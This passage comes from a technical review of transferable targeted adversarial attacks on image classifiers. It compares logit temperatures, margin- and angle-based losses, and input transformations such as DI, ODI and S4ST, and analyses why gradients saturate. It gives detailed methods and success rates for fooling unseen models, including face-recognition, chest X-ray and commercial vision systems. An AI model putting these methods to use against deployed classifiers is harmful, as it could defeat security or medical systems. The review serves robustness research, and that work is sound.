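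Weng and colleagues attribute the similar performance of $T = 5$ and $T = 10$ to the sign function, which discards the gradient's size. This explains why the factor $1/T$ does no harm, but the two temperatures still weight the competing classes differently. Their similar results suggest that a fairly wide range of temperatures works, at least on ResNet-50.

### Letting the logits set their own scale

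An attacker who doesn't know the right temperature for a surrogate can compute one from the logits. Weng and colleagues' margin-based method divides every logit by the gap between the two highest ones:

$$\tilde z_i = \frac{z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}}$$

Once the target has the highest logit, the division always makes its lead over the next class exactly 1. Its softened probability therefore cannot exceed $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, so the factor $1 - p_t$ is always at least about 0.27. On ImageNet the probability is usually far below this limit because the other 998 classes also receive some of the probability.

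Weng and colleagues' code almost certainly treats the divisor as a constant, recomputed at each iteration, although the formula doesn't specify this. If the attack also differentiated the divisor, the gradient would be zero with two classes, because the softened gap would be 1 for every picture. With more classes, the attack could lower the loss by shrinking the target's lead over the second class, since this would push the remaining classes further away relative to that lead. But Weng and colleagues report that the method widens the margin, and the highest logit rose to roughly 160 in their test.

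The margin-based method reached 76.5% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, close to the best fixed temperature. It reached 14.5% from VGG-16 to DenseNet-121, matching the best fixed temperature without any tuning. Combining it with a fixed temperature added almost nothing, which Weng and colleagues attribute to the two gradients having similar directions.

A weakness of this divisor is that it depends on only two logits, so the same margin can produce very different degrees of softening. Suppose the target leads the second class by 10. If the other 998 classes are 20 below the target, dividing by 10 leaves them 2 below, and the target's probability is about 0.7%. If they are 60 below, they end up 6 below, and the probability is about 26%. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) criticises earlier calibrations for this focus on the margin, which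 neglects the standard deviation of the logits. The paper's normalised calibration takes both into account.

Weng and colleagues' angle-based method drops the softmax altogether. It measures only the angle between the picture's features and the target's weights:

$$L_{\cos} = -\frac{w_t \cdot \phi(x)}{\lVert w_t \rVert\,\lVert \phi(x) \rVert}$$

The logit loss can fall just because the feature vector gets longer, which tends to raise the logits of similar classes too. The angle loss falls only when the feature vector turns towards the target class's weights. Its gradient with respect to the features has length $\sin\theta / \lVert\phi\rVert$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the feature vector $\phi$ and those weights. The gradient weakens as the feature vector gets longer, but it vanishes only when the vector points almost exactly along the weights.

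With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this loss worked quickly. Its success rate on DenseNet-121 was 38.9% after 20 iterations, higher than with any temperature, and 77.2% after 300. Combining it with $T = 5$ raised the final rate to 82.4%. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the combination reached 61.9%, while each method alone stopped at about 48%.

These results complicate the case for wide margins. Doubling the features doubles every margin, apart from the constants $b_i$, but leaves the angle loss unchanged, so this loss does not reward wide margins themselves. It still transfers about as well as the best temperature. Po+Trip similarly ignores the overall scale of the logits and stalls, but the angle loss results show that this cannot be the whole reason for its poor results.

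With VGG-16 as the surrogate, attacks using the angle loss transferred to ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 on only 0.5% of the images, no better than with ordinary cross-entropy. Weng and colleagues do not explain why. Raising the temperature largely offset this failure. The angle loss's success rate on DenseNet-121 rose to 2.3% with $T = 5$ and to 13.3% with $T = 20$, slightly less than with $T = 20$ alone.

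In *On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks*, Sun and colleagues also transform the logits before passing them to the loss. They call this the Adversarial Optimization Scheme (AOS) and use it to correct both cross-entropy and Po+Trip. Po+Trip's loss depends only on the relative sizes of the logits, so dividing them by a fixed temperature would change neither the loss nor its gradient. AOS must therefore do something other than divide by a constant. Sun and colleagues report considerable gains in targeted transfer, including for low-ranked targets and defended victim models.

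### Unlikely targets and trained generators

Softening helps most when the target is a class that the network considers very unlikely for the original picture. Weng and colleagues varied the target's original rank, again from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121:

| Loss | 2nd-ranked target | 500th | 1,000th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 77.4 | 23.7 | 7.0 |
| $T = 5$ | 91.3 | 75.8 | 58.8 |
| $T = 10$ | 89.0 | 79.2 | 62.5 |
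| Margin-based | 87.4 | 51.6 | 23.0 |
| Angle-based | 92.4 | 79.2 | 66.3 |
| Logit loss | 83.7 | 71.5 | 52.4 |

The margin-based method does much worse here on low-ranked targets. One possible reason is that, until the target reaches the top two, the divisor measures the gap between two other classes. If those classes are nearly tied, the divisor may be less than 1, which sharpens the probabilities instead of softening them. A low-ranked target probably takes longer to reach the top two.

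But the figures for cross-entropy and the margin-based method look too low. A target unrelated to the picture should rank around 500th on average, so the middle column should resemble the main results on the standard targets. The logit loss and $T = 5$ differ from those results by at most 2 points, whereas cross-entropy reaches 23.7% instead of 42.7%, and the margin-based method 51.6% instead of 76.5%. Some other difference between the two experiments may have affected the results for these two losses. The advantage of $T = 5$ would still be large, at about 34 points instead of 52, when compared with the 25.1% that Zhao and colleagues measured for the lowest-ranked target.

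The same change also improves attacks that do not optimise each picture separately. Weng and colleagues trained generators, networks that produce the alteration for a picture in a single pass, each for one fixed target. They used 50,000 ImageNet pictures, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Averaged over ten targets, using $T = 5$ instead of ordinary cross-entropy raised the success rate from 80.2% to 92.0% across the surrogate and four victims, and from 76.0% to 90.2% on the victims alone. The angle loss reached 93.6% on the victims, while an earlier and more elaborate training loss, which needs real pictures of the target class, reached 79.7%.

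Gradient size matters more directly when training a generator. The generator learns from many pictures at once, and under ordinary cross-entropy each picture's gradient has its own factor of $1 - p_t$. Pictures that already fool the surrogate therefore have almost no influence on the next update, even if they would not fool a victim. A temperature lets them influence training for longer. No sign function removes these differences between pictures, because training adds their gradients together before updating the generator's weights.

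### Where softening adds little

In untargeted attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, $T = 5$ raised the success rate only from 85.2% to 86.8%. The theory predicts a small gain, because an untargeted attack escapes saturation once it succeeds. On Google Cloud Vision, the logit loss produced the target label for 16 of 100 pictures, $T = 5$ for 15 and the margin-based method for 12, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

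The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues found no benefit over the logit loss either. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, their version of Weng and colleagues' attack had an average success rate of 11.0% against the twelve other networks and defences, compared with 11.2% for the logit loss. Their version fooled the surrogate on only 56.5% of the pictures, so many attacks had failed before saturation could matter. The benchmark also left out random resizing and probably used newer ResNet-50 weights, which could change how far apart the logits grow and so how much softening them helps.

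Softening still helped when Weng and colleagues combined it with a stronger input transformation, which pastes the picture onto a randomly chosen 3D object before each gradient computation. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack averaged 53.4% over nine victim models with its usual logit loss, 55.5% with $T = 5$ and 57.2% with the margin-based method. The transformation can also soften the surrogate's prediction. A temperature only rescales existing logits, so the classes keep their order, whereas a transformed picture produces new logits, in which the target's lead may be smaller and the strongest competing classes may be different.

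## How do input transformations keep the surrogate from saturating?

With an input transformation, the attack computes its gradient on a transformed copy of the image, such as a randomly resized one. The attack fitted its alteration to the untransformed image, so the alteration works less well on the copy, and the surrogate assigns the target a lower probability $p_t$. The factor $1-p_t$ now depends on this lower probability, so it stays well above zero.

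### The gradient at a transformed copy

With a random transformation $T$, the attack minimises the average loss over all the copies that $T$ can produce, within the usual budget:

$$\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_T\big[J(T(x'),t)\big]$$

Computing the exact average would take too many copies, so attacks estimate it from a few. DI, the random resizing and padding method of Xie and colleagues, draws one new copy per iteration, so it averages only across iterations.

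In each iteration, the attack makes a copy $u = T(x_k)$, runs the surrogate on it and computes the gradient with respect to the copy's pixels. The chain rule converts this into a gradient with respect to the pixels of $x_k$. The attack then updates $x_k$ and discards the copy. With the factor in front, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x J(T(x_k),t) = \big(1-p_t(u)\big)\left(\frac{\partial T}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} D(u)^{\top}\Big(\sum_{i\neq t} q_i(u)\,w_i - w_t\Big)$$

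This formula differs from the one for the plain image in two ways. The factor, the rivals' shares $q_i$ and the Jacobian $D$ are evaluated at the copy, and the matrix $\partial T/\partial x$ maps the result back to the original pixels. In resizing, each pixel of the copy is a weighted average of a few neighbouring pixels in the original, and the matrix distributes the copy pixel's derivative among them with the same weights. Padding does not depend on the image, so it contributes nothing. A pixel outside a random crop has a derivative of zero in that iteration, so only momentum can change it.

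The target's probability falls on the resized copy probably because much of the alteration is a fine pattern that depends on exact pixel positions. Resizing blurs and shifts this pattern but leaves a dog recognizable. Liu and colleagues therefore treat simple transformations as a defense placed in front of the surrogate, and use an image's success against this defended surrogate to estimate its success against unknown victim models.

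A transformed copy of the image can also introduce new classes that compete with the target. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a picture of a vase to show how strongly ResNet-50's confidence in different classes varies with the picture's size. At larger sizes, the leading class dominates much less. Peng and colleagues argue that networks trained with one label per picture respond to one main object at a given size and ignore the rest. Resizing therefore changes which classes compete with the target, which changes the gradient's direction as well as its magnitude.

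To measure this, Peng and colleagues took the 50 classes that the surrogate ranked highest for an unaltered picture at a given size. They recorded how low those classes ranked for the adversarial version at the same size, and averaged this over several enlargements and reductions. When the attack used a wider range of sizes, these classes fell further and the adversarial images transferred better to 14 victim models. Larger falls also went with better transfer among attacks that do not resize the image. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation over a limited set of methods, but it fits the idea that a good transformation makes the attack suppress competing classes that it would miss with the plain image alone.

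### An example with four copies

Suppose the target's logit exceeds that of a single rival by 15 on the plain image but by only 1 on a resized copy. The factor $1-p_t$ is then about 0.0000003 on the plain image and about 0.27 on the copy, almost 900,000 times as large. The loss is practically zero on the plain image, but it is 0.31 on the copy, so the attack can still reduce it there.

When an attack averages the cross-entropy gradients of several copies, this difference determines which copies contribute most to the step. The table gives the shares of the total weight for the plain image and three transformed copies, assuming their gradients would be equally long without the factor. On the last copy, the target's logit is still 2 below its rival's.

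| Target's margin on the copy | Factor $1-p_t$ | Share under cross-entropy | Share with a temperature of 5 | Share under the logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0000003 | 0.00003% | 4% | 25% |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.03% | 13% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 23% | 36% | 25% |
| −2 | 0.88 | 77% | 47% | 25% |

Under cross-entropy, the one copy that does not yet fool the surrogate contributes over three quarters of the step, and the two copies with wide margins contribute almost nothing. Under the logit loss, all four copies have equal weight because the derivative of the loss with respect to the target's logit is $-1$ at any margin. The attack therefore keeps raising the target's logit even on copies that already fool the surrogate.

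It is unclear which weighting transfers better. A copy on which the attack still fails may resemble an unfamiliar victim model, in which case it should get the extra weight. But it may also just be a bad copy, for example one missing the most useful part of the picture.

The unequal weights also disappear if the attack rescales each copy's gradient before adding it to the others. Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use momentum that divides each iteration's gradient by its L1 norm. With one copy per iteration, this gives every copy the same weight under cross-entropy too, because the copy's larger factor cancels. Plain I-FGSM also weights the copies equally, since each one produces one full-sized step. Apart from rounding, a transformation can help these attacks only by changing the gradient's direction.

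The factor does matter in an attack that sums raw gradients across iterations, because copies with small margins then dominate the sum. It also matters if the attack averages the gradients of several copies within an iteration and then divides by the norm, because the copies get different weights even though each iteration has the same weight.

*Everywhere Attack*, by Zeng, Cui and colleagues, preserves the weights. It first applies DI, then cuts the image into 16 blocks and picks nine at random. Each chosen block becomes a separate image, and the rest of the frame is filled with the dataset's mean colour. The attack computes one loss over these nine images and the whole picture, all with the same target, and adds the gradient to the running sum without dividing by its norm. Under cross-entropy, the blocks that the surrogate does not yet classify as the target should therefore contribute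 most to the step.

The blocks are meant to spread the target's features over the image, because different networks rely on different regions to recognize the target. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, the regions the surrogate relied on covered 38% of those the victim relied on. Adding the blocks raised this to 65%.

The results partly support the weighting argument. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the blocks raised average transfer from 21.1% to 36.8% for cross-entropy and from 38.6% to 49.7% for the logit loss, which narrowed the gap between the losses from 17.5 points to 12.9. With DenseNet-121, the gap narrowed from 15.5 points to 8.0. With Inception-v3, however, the logit loss gained slightly more than cross-entropy. Zeng and colleagues also note that the blocks generally help weak attacks more than strong ones, so where cross-entropy gained more, it may have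 done so simply because it started lower.

### What each transformation does to the image

The mildest common methods change only the image's size and position. The original version of DI enlarges the image by at most about 10% and then pads it. Resized diverse inputs (RDI) does the same, then shrinks the padded image back to the original dimensions. With the same 10% limit, the image ends up at 91% to 100% of its normal size, inside a border of zeros. In targeted attacks, the probability of transforming the image is usually 0.7 for both methods.

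Object-based diverse inputs (ODI) changes the geometry much more. It projects the image onto the surface of a 3D object and renders the object from varying viewpoints, so the alteration has to remain effective despite curvature and foreshortening. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026) imitates a change of viewpoint without a 3D object by moving the four corners of the image to random positions and stretching the picture to fit. The result ranges from a simple shift to a full change of perspective, depending on how freely the corners move.

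The scale-invariant method (SI) scales the brightness of the pixels, not the size of the picture as its name suggests. It makes five copies of the picture by dividing the pixel values by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, then averages the gradients computed on them. In the darkest copy, a change of 16 levels shrinks to one level, although the picture darkens in the same proportion.

SI is closely related to temperature. In a network with only linear layers and rectifiers (units that replace negative values with zero) and no constant terms, dividing every pixel value by 16 also divides every logit by 16. The darkest copy would then have exactly the same effect as a temperature of 16. Real classifiers have constant terms and shift the pixel values before the first layer, so the correspondence is only rough.

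Admix blends a small portion of a picture from another class into the image. The added picture supplies evidence for a competing class, which should lower the target's probability $p_t$. Clean feature mixup does something similar with the features inside the network. If it replaces the adversarial image's features $h$ with $(1-a)h + a h'$, where $h'$ comes from another picture in the same batch, the gradient flowing back to the image is multiplied by the constant $1-a$, but the factor $1-p_t$ now depends on the mixture. The other picture's features can lower $p_t$ enough that the increase in $1-p_t$ far outweighs the reduction from $1-a$.

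The spectrum simulation attack (SSA) decomposes the image into waves of different frequencies, alters them with Gaussian noise and random masking, and transforms the result back into an image. Liu and colleagues observe that this often shifts the colours. Noise in the high-frequency waves should also disturb an adversarial perturbation that consists mainly of fine detail.

Block methods transform different parts of the image differently. The structure invariant attack (SIA) applies a separate random transformation to each block, while block shuffle and rotation (BSR) rearranges the blocks and rotates them slightly. A target pattern that extends across several blocks breaks at their edges, so the attack has to build patterns that work within a single block. DeCoWA instead bends the image elastically and uses an inner optimisation step to constrain the bending. Liang and colleagues describe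 another recent method, SID, which combines resizing at several scales with random padding and the blending of local regions.

S4ST, the method of Liu and colleagues, is based on shrinking and enlarging the picture. With probability 0.9, it draws a relative size at random between $1/r$ and $r$, where $r = 1.7$. If the size is below 1, it shrinks the picture, places it at a random position in the frame, and pads the rest. If the size is above 1, it cuts out a random patch and enlarges it to fill the frame. The copy always has the same dimensions as the original. At the largest size, the patch covers about 35% of the picture's area.

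S4ST adds two further sources of variation. Before resizing, it always applies a randomly chosen flip or change of brightness, contrast, saturation or hue. It also divides the image into six blocks and resizes each one separately. Liu and colleagues chose the flips and colour changes because an image's resistance to them is only weakly related to its resistance to resizing, whereas rotation and shearing overlap heavily with resizing.

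Reverse adversarial perturbation, which Wang and colleagues include in their survey, chooses the copy by search instead of at random. An inner loop searches for the small change to the image that weakens the attack most, and the attack then computes its gradient with that change in place. For a targeted attack, this means looking for a nearby image on which the surrogate is less sure of the target, so the factor is larger there.

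### Overfitting during a run

Liu and colleagues say that transformations vary the features the attack works on and soften the surrogate's predictions. They say the softer predictions reduce gradient vanishing, but they infer this from the gradient's formula.

At each iteration, they measured how closely the surrogate and the victims agreed about the adversarial images. Without a transformation, the surrogate's internal representation of these images quickly diverged from the victims'. Transformations reduced the divergence. The earlier hypothesis was that a victim's margin equals the surrogate's margin plus a discrepancy $d$. The divergence looks like the unfavourable case, where $d$ becomes more negative as the surrogate's margin grows and the victim's margin hardly changes.

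Liu and colleagues used the margin-based version of cross-entropy from Weng and colleagues as their standard loss. It keeps the factor at about 0.27 or more once the target leads. An attack with this loss can overfit badly without saturating, so the divergence is not evidence that the attack's gradient had vanished.

### Why a mild or fixed transformation saturates again

A transformation only postpones saturation if the attack can find an alteration that works on nearly all the copies. For any probability $p$, the value of $1-p$ is at most $-\log p$. Averaging over the copies gives

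$$\mathbb{E}_T\big[1-p_t(T(x))\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_T\big[J(T(x),t)\big]$$

Once the attack reduces its average loss to 0.001, the average factor is also at most 0.001. The gradient stays large only while the attack fails, or barely succeeds, on a substantial share of the copies.

A fixed transformation, such as enlarging every image by exactly 10%, combines with the surrogate to form a new network that never changes. The attack can overfit to this network and saturate it just as it would the surrogate alone. SI's five brightness levels amount to five such networks, which are harder to fool together but still fixed.

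Random resizing within a narrow range is only a little better. A pattern that still works after a 5% enlargement will probably work after an 8% one, so the attack can find one that works across the whole range. The cross-entropy curves of Zhao and colleagues stalled even though every run included DI. At its usual strength, DI delays the stall but does not prevent it.

Liu and colleagues found that resizing could help much more than it did at the usual settings. Minor changes to DI's parameters raised its average transfer success rate over 14 victim models from 22.4% to 36.6%, and similar changes raised RDI's from 27.3% to 41.7%. Combining the two methods, so that the image could be enlarged or shrunk, gave 56.8% at a maximum ratio of 2.4.

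The mild settings go back to an early design rule that a transformation should preserve the loss, meaning that the surrogate's output should hardly change. The factor can be written as $1-e^{-J}$, where $J$ is the loss for the target, so a transformed copy with the same target loss has the same factor and does not reduce saturation. However, the rule concerned the loss for the correct label on clean images. A slight resizing can leave the loss for "dog" unchanged on a clean photograph of a dog and still weaken a perturbation that makes the surrogate classify the photograph as a cat. Even loss-preserving transformations can therefore help at first, before the attack produces perturbations that withstand them.

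DI also leaves the image untransformed in about 30% of iterations. In those iterations, the attack fits the alteration to the plain image, on which the surrogate is most confident. The resulting gradients soon become too small to matter if the attack uses raw momentum. But normalised momentum gives them the same weight as the others, so almost a third of the running sum comes from the image the attack is most likely to overfit to.

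Rounding can make these plain steps worse, because the plain image is the first to pass the margin at which the computed gradient loses the part that raises the target's score. Dividing by the norm then scales the remaining part, which lowers the rival classes' scores, to full length. S4ST largely avoids plain steps because it applies a flip or colour change in every iteration, even when it does not resize the image.

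### Stronger transformations need more iterations

A stronger transformation makes successive gradients less similar. Each gradient contains a part that would help the attack on most transformed copies of the input and a part that helps only on the current copy. Over many iterations, the shared parts add up while the others mostly cancel.

The number of iterations needed rises quickly as the shared part of the gradients shrinks. Suppose every gradient has length 1 and its shared part has length $c$, while the remaining parts point in unrelated directions. After $n$ iterations, the shared parts add up to a length of $nc$ and the remaining parts to about $\sqrt{n(1-c^2)}$. The two lengths are equal after about $1/c^2$ iterations, which is 100 for $c = 0.1$ and 400 for $c = 0.05$, so halving the shared part quadruples the number of iterations. This calculation ignores changes to the image during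 the run, which make older gradients less useful.

In practice, attack runs have also become longer. Liu and colleagues ran their targeted attacks for 900 iterations instead of the usual 300, to suit the more varied copies. They found that the extra iterations especially helped strong transformations, as Peng and colleagues had found with the earlier version of the method.

An attacker can also use the extra computation to process several copies per iteration. Strong untargeted attacks often average the gradients from about 20 copies at each step to get a steadier direction. For targeted attacks with limited computation, Peng and colleagues found that using one copy in each of many iterations works better than using several copies in fewer iterations. This is likely because each new gradient then comes from the latest version of the image, whereas using 20 copies in one iteration improves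 the estimate for only a single step.

More copies per iteration help when there is computation to spare. When Liu and colleagues averaged the gradients from ten copies per iteration, S4ST's success rate on seven vision transformers, which are quite unlike the ResNet-50 surrogate, rose from 73.8% to 83.7%, and ODI's rose from 42.5% to 63.6%. Without any transformation, the rate stayed at 0.3% because the ten copies were identical. The gains suggest that noisy gradients still limited these attacks after 900 iterations. But averaging within an iteration also gives more weight to copies with small margins, so less noise may not be the only reason.

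The transformation itself can add little computing time. On Liu and colleagues' graphics card, an attack without transformations took 1.24 seconds per image, and S4ST took 1.45 seconds. ODI took 5.11 seconds, and SI, with its five copies per iteration, took 6.11. Plain enlargement is also slow, since doubling the width and height gives the surrogate four times as many pixels to process. S4ST avoids this by enlarging only a patch. Most of the extra time it takes compared with older attacks therefore comes from running three times as many iterations.

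Strengthening the transformation improves transfer only up to a point. Liu and colleagues found that transfer improved as they increased the number of separately resized blocks to six, but more blocks brought no further gain within 900 iterations. Shearing the image worked well at low strength but much less well at high strength. Resizing worked over a wider range of strengths and was best with enlargements and reductions by a factor of up to 2.2.

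The best strength also depends on which other transformations the attack uses. When Liu and colleagues used S4ST-style two-way resizing alone, it reached a success rate of 61.6% at its best setting. For the full method, they chose a ratio of 1.7, which reached 58.2% with resizing alone. The full method's blocks and colour changes already make the copies more varied, so milder resizing can suit the combination better. Peng and colleagues point out that a search for the best strength finds it only for a given number of iterations. A transformation that looks too strong after 300 iterations may need a longer run.

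Some distortions may also be harmful because they disrupt the direction of the gradient. Liang and colleagues suggest this happens with elastic deformation, which can bend the picture almost arbitrarily. They compared several geometric changes in untargeted attacks from ResNet-50 to ConViT, a vision transformer. The success rate was 13.7% without a transformation, 23.0% with elastic deformation and 49.3% with changes of perspective, which keep straight lines straight. Since the comparison covers one pair of networks and only untargeted attacks, it can't show where the limit lies for targeted ones.

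A transformation extreme enough to make the copy unrecognisable would keep the factor close to 1 throughout the attack, because the surrogate would give the target almost no probability. The gradient would not shrink, but it would contain very little information about how to make the original image look like the target, so the surrogate must still be able to recognise enough of the copy.

A surrogate's training partly determines how much distortion it can handle. Most image classifiers are trained on random crops enlarged to a standard size, which teaches them to recognise objects at many scales. Liu and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 with narrower crops or none, and found that attacks with input transformations transferred less well from these surrogates.

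Liu and colleagues had to weaken the method for face recognition, reducing the maximum resizing ratio from 1.7 to 1.4 and leaving out the blocks and colour changes. They did this because face recognition networks, which train on faces that software has already aligned and resized to a standard size, tolerated a narrower range of transformations than ordinary classifiers did. For chest X-rays, the settings for ordinary photographs worked unchanged.

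## Do transformations help because they keep gradients large?

Input transformations change the gradient's direction as well as keeping it large, so the better transfer could have another cause. The attack may overfit less to one surrogate, or it may use features that other networks share. It may also find a perturbation that works on many views of the same image, in which case a victim model might behave much like one more view. These explanations overlap, but they imply different results when the loss, the transformation or the surrogate changes.

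### Success rates under a single loss

If transformations helped only by preventing saturation, they would add little to an attack whose loss already resists it. Liu and colleagues ran such an attack for 900 iterations with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They changed only the transformation between runs, and always used momentum, smoothing and the margin-based loss of Weng and colleagues. The table gives average transfer success rates, in percent, for seven convolutional networks and seven vision transformers.

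| Transformation | All 14 victims | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Admix | 2.1 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| SI (brightness) | 4.4 | 7.3 | 1.5 |
| SSA (frequencies) | 19.8 | 31.9 | 7.8 |
| DI | 22.4 | 32.8 | 12.0 |
| RDI | 27.3 | 39.4 | 15.3 |
| ODI (3D objects) | 58.1 | 73.7 | 42.5 |
| BSR (blocks) | 60.0 | 77.2 | 42.9 |
| S4ST | 83.0 | 92.3 | 73.8 |

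Even with the loss repaired so that the softmax could not saturate, the attack without a transformation succeeded on fewer than 1% of images. Most of the transformations' benefit must therefore have come from something other than preventing saturation.

The SI result supports the same conclusion. SI works roughly like a higher temperature and computes five gradients per iteration, but it reached only 4.4%. This suggests that further softening adds little once the loss is already soft.

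The pattern also appears with surrogates other than ResNet-50. S4ST raised success on the convolutional victims from 1.7% to 86.7% with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, and from 1.5% to 76.8% with VGG-16.

The loss still matters when the attack uses a transformation. Zhao and colleagues' main runs all included DI, yet the logit loss usually transferred much better than cross-entropy. Each remedy therefore makes the other more useful. A plausible reason is that a better loss lets the attack keep changing the image, while the transformation determines how much of that change carries over to other networks.

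Peng and colleagues reported only minor differences between losses, which seems to conflict with this. But they averaged over victim models that are difficult to fool, and a large relative gain can look minor when success is rare, as it was in Zhao and colleagues' runs against Inception-v3.

Success rates from different studies are not comparable, because the victims and settings differ. They can be far apart even for victims of the same design. Using ODI with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Liu and colleagues reached 73.2% on MobileNet-v2 and 64.3% on Inception-v3. Wang and colleagues reached 23.9% and 28.9% with the same method and the same 1,000 images, but Wang and colleagues ran 300 iterations instead of 900, reduced the images to 224 pixels a side and used momentum without smoothing.

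The near-zero rate without transformations is also specific to one setup. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, attacks using the logit loss averaged about 11% without any resizing. The comparison in the table above is more reliable because only the transformation changed.

### Gradient size compared with transfer

Liu and colleagues also tested the gradient-size explanation directly. They ran twelve attacks, one of them without a transformation, in 40 settings. For each setting, they averaged the gradient's L2 norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) over 900 iterations and 1,000 images. They compared this average with how much the attack raised the probability that the victims gave the target class.

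When the strength of a single method varied, larger gradients often went with better transfer. Across different methods, the correlation was weak, and a method with large gradients could transfer poorly. The pattern within methods rests on few cases, because only DI, SSA, SIA and DeCoWA were tested at more than one strength. The larger gradients also may not be what improves transfer. A stronger transformation enlarges the gradient by lowering the surrogate's confidence in the target, but it also makes the transformed copies more varied, and that variety may explain the better transfer.

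The attack in these runs used normalised momentum, so gradient size could not directly affect the image. A large gradient could only be a sign of something else that helps, such as a copy on which the attack has not yet succeeded. The weak correlation therefore doesn't rule out an effect of gradient size in attacks that add up raw gradients.

Gradient norms are hard to compare across methods because backpropagating through a transformation rescales the gradient, regardless of what the softmax does. If a transformation halves the picture's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels, the derivative for each original pixel is a quarter of the derivative for the averaged pixel, and the gradient's L2 norm falls by half. If the transformation instead doubles the width and height by repeating each pixel, the derivatives for the four repeated pixels add up. The norm doubles if they are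 equal and falls to zero if they cancel. SI's darkest copy divides every pixel value by 16, which also shrinks the gradient by a factor of 16.

The margin-based loss adds another distortion because its gradient contains the reciprocal of the gap between the two highest logits. If one transformation leaves a gap of 20 and another a gap of 5, the first gradient will be a quarter the size of the second even when the softened probabilities are identical. Recording the surrogate's ordinary $1-p_t$ on each copy would avoid both distortions and measure saturation directly.

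In a second measurement, too, larger gradients did not go with better transfer. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) studied untargeted attacks with a form of DI that shrinks the picture and pads it. The study averaged the gradients from 20 randomly transformed copies of a clean picture. On an ordinary ResNet-50, where DI improves transfer, the averaged gradient was only 0.24 times as long as the plain gradient. It was 1.29 times as long on three surrogates trained to resist attacks, where DI makes transfer worse.

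Disagreement between the copies' gradients, rather than small gradients in each copy, could account for nearly all of the shrinkage to 0.24. Twenty equally long gradients at right angles to one another have an average about 0.22 times as long as each of them. Jiang and Chen caution that cancellation and the scaling caused by resizing can both alter this ratio. They also measured it while resizing copies to as little as 60% of the side length, whereas their main attacks went no lower than 90%.

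### Attacks that seek small gradients

Some untargeted attacks deliberately favour small gradients. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of methods that look for flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the image barely alter the loss. The reasoning is that an image at a sharp peak depends on exact details of the surrogate, while an image in a flat region is more likely to fool a slightly different network. One of these methods, PGN, penalises the gradient's norm directly, and Niu and colleagues credit it with better transfer.

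Such methods have had mixed results. When Jiang and Chen transferred attacks from ResNet-50 to the transformer Swin-B, PGN succeeded on 21.8% of the images, slightly fewer than the 23.9% for momentum alone. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, reverse adversarial perturbation, which also searches for flat regions, fooled VGG-16 on 87.8% of the images, compared with 57.9% for momentum alone.

When a targeted attack saturates, the loss has almost no gradient at the image itself but can still rise steeply when the image is resized, so the region around the image isn't necessarily flat. Random transformations lower the loss on the resized copies too, which flattens it over a wider range of changes. This flattening could help transfer whether the gradient at the image itself is large or small.

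### Features that other networks share

Liu and colleagues argue that transformations help mainly by keeping the surrogate's features aligned with those of other networks. To measure this alignment, they took 1,000 pictures and found each one's 100 nearest neighbours among the rest, once using the surrogate's features and once using a victim's. The alignment score is the share of neighbours that appear in both lists.

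The alignment between the surrogate and the victims fell from 0.42 on clean images to 0.12 on adversarial images made without a transformation. That is close to chance, since two unrelated networks would score about 0.10 when each list contains 100 of the 999 other images.

The change came mostly from the surrogate. Comparing each network's features before and after the attack gave a similarity of 0.10 for the surrogate, again the level of chance, and 0.32 for the victims. The attack had completely rearranged the pictures in the surrogate's feature space but only partly in the victims'.

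These scores describe overfitting well but don't fully explain it, because low alignment on finished images is partly a consequence of failed transfer. If the images had fooled both networks, both would have grouped them by target class, and the alignment would have risen again.

On other kinds of images, attacks without transformations harmed the victim models more when alignment fell less. For chest X-rays, alignment fell from 0.34 on clean images to 0.07 on adversarial ones, and the attack lowered the victims' average AUC only from 0.82 to 0.78. AUC measures how well a model separates two groups, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. For faces, alignment fell only from 0.24 to 0.18, and the attack lowered the AUC from 0.96 to 0.72.

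Liu and colleagues devised a measure called self-alignment to predict which transformations would help without testing them on a victim model. It compares the surrogate's features for overfitted adversarial images after transformation with its features for the clean images. A high score means the transformation largely undoes the attack and restores the image's ordinary features.

Resizing scored highest, and over the widest range of strengths. It also did best when each basic transformation was used on its own in a full attack, with an average success rate of 58.0%, compared with 48.8% for shearing and 48.4% for changes of perspective.

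Self-alignment doesn't distinguish this explanation from the gradient-size one, because a transformation that restores the features of a dog also lowers the surrogate's probability for the target. The two explanations imply different results when the transformation is too strong. A badly distorted copy no longer looks like the target, so the gradient stays large, but it no longer looks like an ordinary dog either. Strong shearing gives weaker results, which fits the alignment explanation better than the gradient-size one.

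### Alterations that work on many views

Peng and colleagues proposed the self-universal hypothesis. If resizing an image gives more weight to content that a network usually ignores, a perturbation that pushes all of this content towards the target class should transfer better, because another network may rely on different parts of the image.

They drew the idea from attacks that train a generator on many photographs. Such attacks transfer better with more training photographs. Attacks on a single photograph also transfer better as the range of resized copies widens, so varied copies of one photograph seem to partly substitute for additional photographs.

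Liu and colleagues also applied twelve basic transformations to the finished images from the same 40 settings they had used for gradient size, and measured how much probability the surrogate still gave the target. For most geometric changes, such as rotation and resizing, this score tracked transfer across methods much more closely than gradient size did. The relation also held for attacks that never resize the image, such as SSA, so it doesn't merely reflect attacks doing well on the transformation used to optimise them. For colour changes, the score predicted transfer well only within a single method.

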